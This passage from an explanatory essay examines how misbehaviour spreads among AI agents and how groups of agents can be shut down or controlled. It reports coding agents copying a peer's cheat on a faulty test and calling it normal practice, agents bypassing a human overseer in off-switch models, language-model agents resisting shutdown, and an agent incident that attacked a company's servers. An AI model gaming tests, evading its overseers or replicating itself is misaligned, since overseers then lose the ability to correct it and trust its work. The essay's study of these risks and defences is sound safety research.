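| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average effect is small because several models had already chosen an answer before the peer posted. In 86 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the expected wrong answer into its code before the fourth teammate posted, and it never read the message. DeepSeek had not yet chosen, and its behaviour changed a lot in response to both the honest and the cheating peer. Agents also repeated the cheating peer's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent called it normal practice after hearing from a cheating peer, compared with 3.4 per cent when the peer was silent. Some described cheating as "the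 team norm", though only one teammate had admitted to it.

Both readings of the July incident therefore describe real effects. A peer's example can change what an agent does, but an agent under enough pressure may cheat without one. However, neither experiment tested the research model behind most of the attack, and special-casing a faulty test is a much smaller step than breaking into a company's servers.

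### The reproduction number

Whether a behaviour dies out or takes over depends on how many others each agent passes it to. Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases that one case causes the *reproduction number*, *R*. If *c* agents read an agent's work and each copies it with probability *p*, then

*R* = *c* × *p*.

Suppose each agent that adopts a shortcut passes it to six new readers, and each reader has a one in four chance of adopting it. Then *R* is 1.5, and starting from one adopter, the tenth round of copying produces about 58 new adopters on average. If the chance of adoption drops to one in ten, *R* is 0.6, and only 2.5 agents adopt the shortcut on average, including the first. As with *g* for the booksellers' prices, the spread tends to grow when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

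Chance matters while there are few adopters. Even at *R* = 1.5, there is an 18 per cent chance that none of the first six readers copies the shortcut. Later, growth slows because many readers have already adopted it.

A large audience can make a rare response dangerous. If a message reaches 1,000 agents and each has a one in 500 chance of acting on it, *R* is 2, so the message would spread. A developer who showed that message to one agent 100 times would still have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no harmful response, and could wrongly conclude that the message was safe.

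Agents that never copy a behaviour slow its spread as vaccinated people slow the spread of a disease. If each agent with the behaviour would otherwise pass it to *R* others on average, agents that never copy must make up more than 1 − 1/*R* of a well-mixed population to bring that average below 1. This threshold is a third if *R* is 1.5, but more than four fifths if each agent has six readers who copy it nine times in ten, which makes *R* 5.4. Adding a few agents with a resistant model would therefore do little against a behaviour that the rest copy almost every time.

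### One cheat among 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment shows why *R* is hard to measure. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the agents that were not planted that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, or by a factor of about 1.4 a round.

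That factor is not *R*, because much of the early cheating did not come from the planted agent. Only six agents in each network could see its code, but about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents (11 per cent) cheated. A separate experiment suggests that the others cheated after seeing honest agents fail. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, although they had no cheat to copy, whereas none cheated when the record was empty. Honest failures can therefore set off cheating in many places at once, which an observer could mistake for fast copying.

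Agents with at least one cheating neighbour still cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents when links were random and 26 per cent when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. This would make sense if cheating in a tight cluster kept reaching the same few agents, but the experiment was too small to establish the difference.

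On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, and all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. The model and the instructions against cheating were the same as on the first problem, so a value of *R* measured on one task may not help predict its value on another.

### Large populations and real influence

Size alone does not make a population hard to control. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. If those agents do not change their behaviour in response to one another's posts, *R* is close to zero, and an observer could predict the whole network by studying its members separately.

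Agents can write similar posts because they copy one another, because they run on the same model, or because their owners gave them similar instructions, so similarity alone does not show influence. A network with a few very popular accounts and many obscure ones would resemble human networks, but that pattern can also arise without any agent changing its behaviour. To show influence, researchers have to compare agents that saw a post with similar agents that did not, as Vaid did with the planted cheats.

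Any striking post by an agent could plausibly have been prompted by a person. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and a shared chat service for two weeks in February 2026, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the tools for scheduling their own actions, and they often asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. Unsafe practices did pass from one agent to another, but Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures happen.

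Ozer and colleagues also saw little spread when they left agents to themselves. Only 60 of their 1,260 agents posted in the team chat, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the three ordinary members of a team made one another cheat. The scripted peer had influence partly because the researchers made sure it spoke. In the July incident, by contrast, agents had a strong reason to talk, since many were stuck and others might have the answer.

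### Warnings, labels and filters

Simple defences worked well in Vaid's experiments if they came early. The table gives the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One honest warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |
| Two honest warnings, in a separate experiment | 76% | 2.5% |
| Honest agents post warnings in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |
| A line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

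In the first three rows, the cheat was not marked as accepted. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the warning was the same but the cheat was unlabelled. An automatic check that approves bad work can therefore undo much of the good that an honest agent does. The warning's position also mattered, as a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code had almost no effect.

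Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record, where other agents could see how they worked. Of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system accepts any work, and suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

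Replacing the agent helped more. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the influence lay in the conversation. OpenAI's accidental wipe of the message board in July had no such lasting effect, because agents still faced the impossible tasks that had led them to seek help.

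In the study by Ozer and colleagues, telling agents that someone was watching roughly doubled the share that broke the ban on discussing their tasks, from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of the messages that broke the ban pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead, so part of what the researchers counted as rule-breaking was an attempt to report a problem.

Ideas can also carry instructions to pass themselves on. Anderson describes two studies of this kind. In *Mind viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Anderson doubts how far this result extends, because ideas that researchers invent for a test may spread less well than those that would survive in a real population of agents. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal associations, where a message can pass on a trait without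 openly expressing it, so a filter that searches for harmful content is much less likely to catch it.

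## Shutting down and directing several agents: formal results

If warnings and filters fail to stop a harmful behaviour from spreading, an operator can still switch the agents off, unless the agents prevent it. Computer scientists call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Mathematical models can show when an agent has a reason to be corrigible, and whether it still has that reason when other agents are present.

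### One agent with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or press the switch.

Suppose the robot's action is worth either +6 or −4 to the person, with equal odds, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average. If the robot instead waits and leaves the switch alone, the person allows the action when it is worth 6 and presses the switch when it is worth −4. Waiting is therefore worth (6 + 0)/2 = 3 on average, which is 2 more than acting at once.

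In general, if *U* is the value of the action and the person always decides correctly, the robot's gain from waiting is

*Δ* = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0)}.

The first term is the gain compared with switching off, here 6 × ½ = 3. The second is the gain compared with acting at once, here 4 × ½ = 2. *Δ* is the smaller of the two, because the robot would otherwise choose the better of these options. *Δ* is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

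The result holds only if the robot's reward depends on the action's value to the person. A robot that earned 6 points for the action whatever its value to the person would have no reason to wait. The person's decision also has to depend on that value. If lightning, rather than the person, switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *ε*, waiting is worth 3 − 5*ε*, so the robot should wait only if the person errs less than 40 per cent of the time.

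A robot that is certain the action is worth 6 should bypass the switch if there is any chance of human error. This can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will bypass the switch for the same reason. Making robots very unsure of everything does not solve the problem, because they then achieve less for the people they serve, especially when they have many actions to choose from.

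The model also treats the person as the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the value another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### Two agents and one overseer

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that are corrigible individually remain corrigible as a group. In the model, each agent has its own action and decides whether to take it, wait or switch off. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They all receive the same payoff as the person who oversees them, so they have no conflict of interest, but they may disagree about what that payoff will be.

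The overseer knows the true values but makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Faced with a single action worth *u*, the overseer allows it with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. At *β* = 1, the overseer allows an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 3 about 95 per cent of the time. If an agent's beliefs about its action follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent on its own will wait exactly when

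|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

When *σ* and *β* both equal 1, the agent waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts if *μ* is higher, and switches itself off if *μ* is lower.

In the paper's example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to be worth −0.48, each with a variance of 1. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40 to 60, and the result is worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the campaigns' values when run alone. The table gives each agent's expected value, with agent 1's first.

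| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would defer if it were alone, because with the other agent off it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

Suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 2 keeps waiting, since it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from acting. But agent 1 expects 0.41 from acting and only 0.39 from waiting, so it stops deferring and acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 keeps acting, because waiting would lower its expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to bypass the manager, although each expects a higher payoff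 if both wait.

Agent 1 bypasses the manager because, if it waits, the manager could run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. A manager who never made mistakes would do this only when it was best, so neither agent could gain by removing that option. The breakdown therefore depends on both human error and the agents' disagreement.

### When corrigibility composes

Agrawal and colleagues determine whether an agent will wait while the other acts from its *marginal contribution*, the difference its action makes when the other agent acts anyway. The agent waits exactly when this difference passes the test for a single agent.

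For agent 1 in the advertising example, the difference is

0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, which gives a limit of 0.16, so it acts. Sharing the budget reduced the expected gain by only a fifth but the variance by about two thirds, so agent 1 has much less uncertainty for the manager to resolve.

If the payoffs simply add up, as they might for two campaigns with separate budgets and unrelated products, agent 1's marginal contribution is *u*₁ whatever agent 2 does, so the test is the same as when agent 1 is alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case a group of any size is corrigible if and only if every member is.

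A small interaction between the campaigns can break the guarantee. Suppose the two together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other campaign is running, the agent expects to add 0.55, so it acts.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that failure is the norm when payoffs are not additive, and they report it for many ways of combining payoffs. But their advertising agents were close to the limit, at 0.48 out of 0.5. If each had expected 0.15 from its own campaign and −0.15 from the other's, both would have waited whatever the other did. A more reliable manager would also have helped. At *β* = 0.4, where the manager allows an action worth 1 about 92 per cent of the time, the original agents would each wait even if the other acted. A developer who knows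 how the payoffs combine could therefore leave a safety margin, although testing each agent alone would not show how large it must be.

These theorems apply to idealised agents that know one another's beliefs and calculate expected payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it, so real agents may not meet even the single-agent condition. Communication might help agents agree to wait, but it would also let them mislead one another, and Agrawal and colleagues leave this question to later work.

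### Planning for agents that see different things

Even a group of agents that always obeys can be hard to direct. Suppose a planner writes instructions in advance for several agents that share a goal, but each agent sees only part of the situation and cannot tell the others what it sees. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied tasks of this kind with a limited number of steps, and how fast the computation needed to find the best instructions grows with the size of the problem.

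| Agents | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One, with full information | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One, with partial information | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more, with different partial information | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial, most likely doubly exponential |

"Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. For a problem of size 10, a polynomial such as *n*³ gives 1,000 steps, the exponential 2ⁿ gives 1,024, and the doubly exponential 2^(2ⁿ) gives a 309-digit number.

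The jump occurs because the agents' plans depend on one another. A robot that receives one of two signals before each of ten moves can have 2,046 different histories, counting the shorter ones. With one robot, the planner can work backwards from the last move, finding the best choice for each history separately. With two, each robot's best move depends on what the other will do after every history it might have had, so the planner has to choose two complete plans together. If there are two possible moves each time, each robot has 2^2046 possible plans.

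In the conference version of the paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman prove the result with a puzzle about tiling a square floor. Only certain types of tile may lie next to each other, and one corner must have a particular type. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. Both lose a point if they name different types for the same square, name types for adjacent squares that aren't allowed next to each other, or name the wrong type for the corner.

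The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they both follow the same valid plan for the entire floor. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two squares on a floor of more than a million squares, so a short description of the game can define a very large puzzle. A single agent that saw both squares would not need a plan, because it could name any two tiles that fit together.

### What a worst-case result means in practice

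The theorem rules out a fast method that finds the best plan for every such problem, and a more capable AI planner is under the same limit. The theorem does not mean that most such problems are hard. Operators can also often use a plan that works well enough, although finding one guaranteed to be close to the best can be just as hard in the worst case.

Many real tasks also have a structure that makes planning easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, and if the agents' observations together reveal the full situation. NP-complete problems can still be hard, but people routinely solve large ones. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a similar task, because they could prove parts of the theorem separately.

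If agents could share everything they see, instantly and at no cost, the problem would be the same as for a single agent with partial information. But communication usually takes time or money, so an operator has to decide which observations are worth sharing. Having several agents also adds less to the difficulty when there is no time limit, because the problem is already so hard for one agent with partial information. Under several common definitions of the best plan, no algorithm can solve every case of that single-agent problem without a time limit.

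The theorem concerns directing agents and has little bearing on shutting them down, because an operator with access to every agent can switch them all off without first working out the best plan for any of them. The theorem also does not cover agents that learn as they go, whose behaviour may not reach an equilibrium even in small games.

### Which controls need a common owner

Both the off-switch game and the planning problem assume a single authority over all the agents. In a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe which controls remain when that authority is divided or absent.

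| Setting | Who can stop the agents | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner can stop all of them | Shutdown that reaches sub-agents, time limits, caps on numbers and resources, power to undo actions |
| Several owners under shared rules | Each owner can stop its own, and a shared platform may be able to pause all | Automatic pauses, delays before deals become final, shared identities and logs, joint testing |
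| No common authority | Each owner can stop only its own | Voluntary identity standards, caps on one's own agents, less capable models, treating other agents as untrusted |

A common owner still has to build a way to stop every agent. Suppose one agent starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more. If the owner shuts down only the first, 110 agents keep running. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which every agent passes the stop signal to the agents it started. Time limits stop any agents that miss the signal. But time limits alone would fail if an agent could keep starting replacements, so the owner also needs to cap the total number of agents.

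The owner of a group of agents may not notice a problem in time. OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its security alert came only after the attack ended.

When several organisations are involved, one of them may be unable to undo what its own agent has done. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then notices the mistake during the negotiations and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The buyer could cancel the order if the seller were part of the same company, but because it isn't, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could address this problem on its own by having the agent check its authority again just before it commits. The marketplace could also allow a cooling-off period, but that requires rules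 that bind both sides.

The operator of a shared marketplace could also slow or pause all trading automatically when activity passes a threshold, as stock exchanges do. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact threshold secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below it.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates what can go wrong when overseers are separate. Two countries each have a cyber-defence agent that can respond to a threat at once or wait for its own government. In the example's invented payoffs, each side gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. With these payoffs, an agent should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one in three. A credible promise to wait might therefore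 keep both waiting, but neither government can order the other's agent to honour it.

On the open internet, nobody can require agents to identify themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest standards that let an agent prove who is responsible for it, but these cover only owners who choose to adopt them. Without such standards, even counting the owners is hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

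The report gathers these proposals from research and existing standards but does not test how well they work. Some depend on systems that do not exist yet, such as monitoring of all the agents in an open environment.

### One powerful agent or many weak ones

A single agent may be harder to stop than a population. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced AI system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, at Go. A thousand simple agents may have no way to resist a shutdown, whereas one very capable agent might anticipate it and take precautions. Planning is also difficult for the agents themselves. A group that tried to evade its operator without sharing information would face the problem that Bernstein and colleagues describe, but a single agent would not. OpenAI's agents reduced this difficulty in July by setting up a message board,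 so operators have a reason to control the channels between agents.

Whether one powerful agent is worse than many weak ones also depends on how much damage the last few agents can do. Suppose an operator has a 90 per cent chance of stopping one powerful agent, and a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of a thousand weak ones, independently of the others. On average ten of the weak agents will keep running, and the chance of stopping all of them is only 0.004 per cent. If harm is proportional to the number of agents still running, the operator prevents on average 99 per cent of the weak group's harm and 90 per cent of the powerful agent's. But if any one agent can leak a password, the weak group is much more dangerous.

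This comparison changes both the number of agents and their ability. If the powerful agent were copied a thousand times, one of the copies could still do whatever the original would have done, and the operator would have to stop them all. A single agent could also create such a population by copying itself onto other computers, which Reid and colleagues call *rogue replication*. They expect this to require a highly capable model, so they suggest using less capable models where nobody could shut down all the copies.
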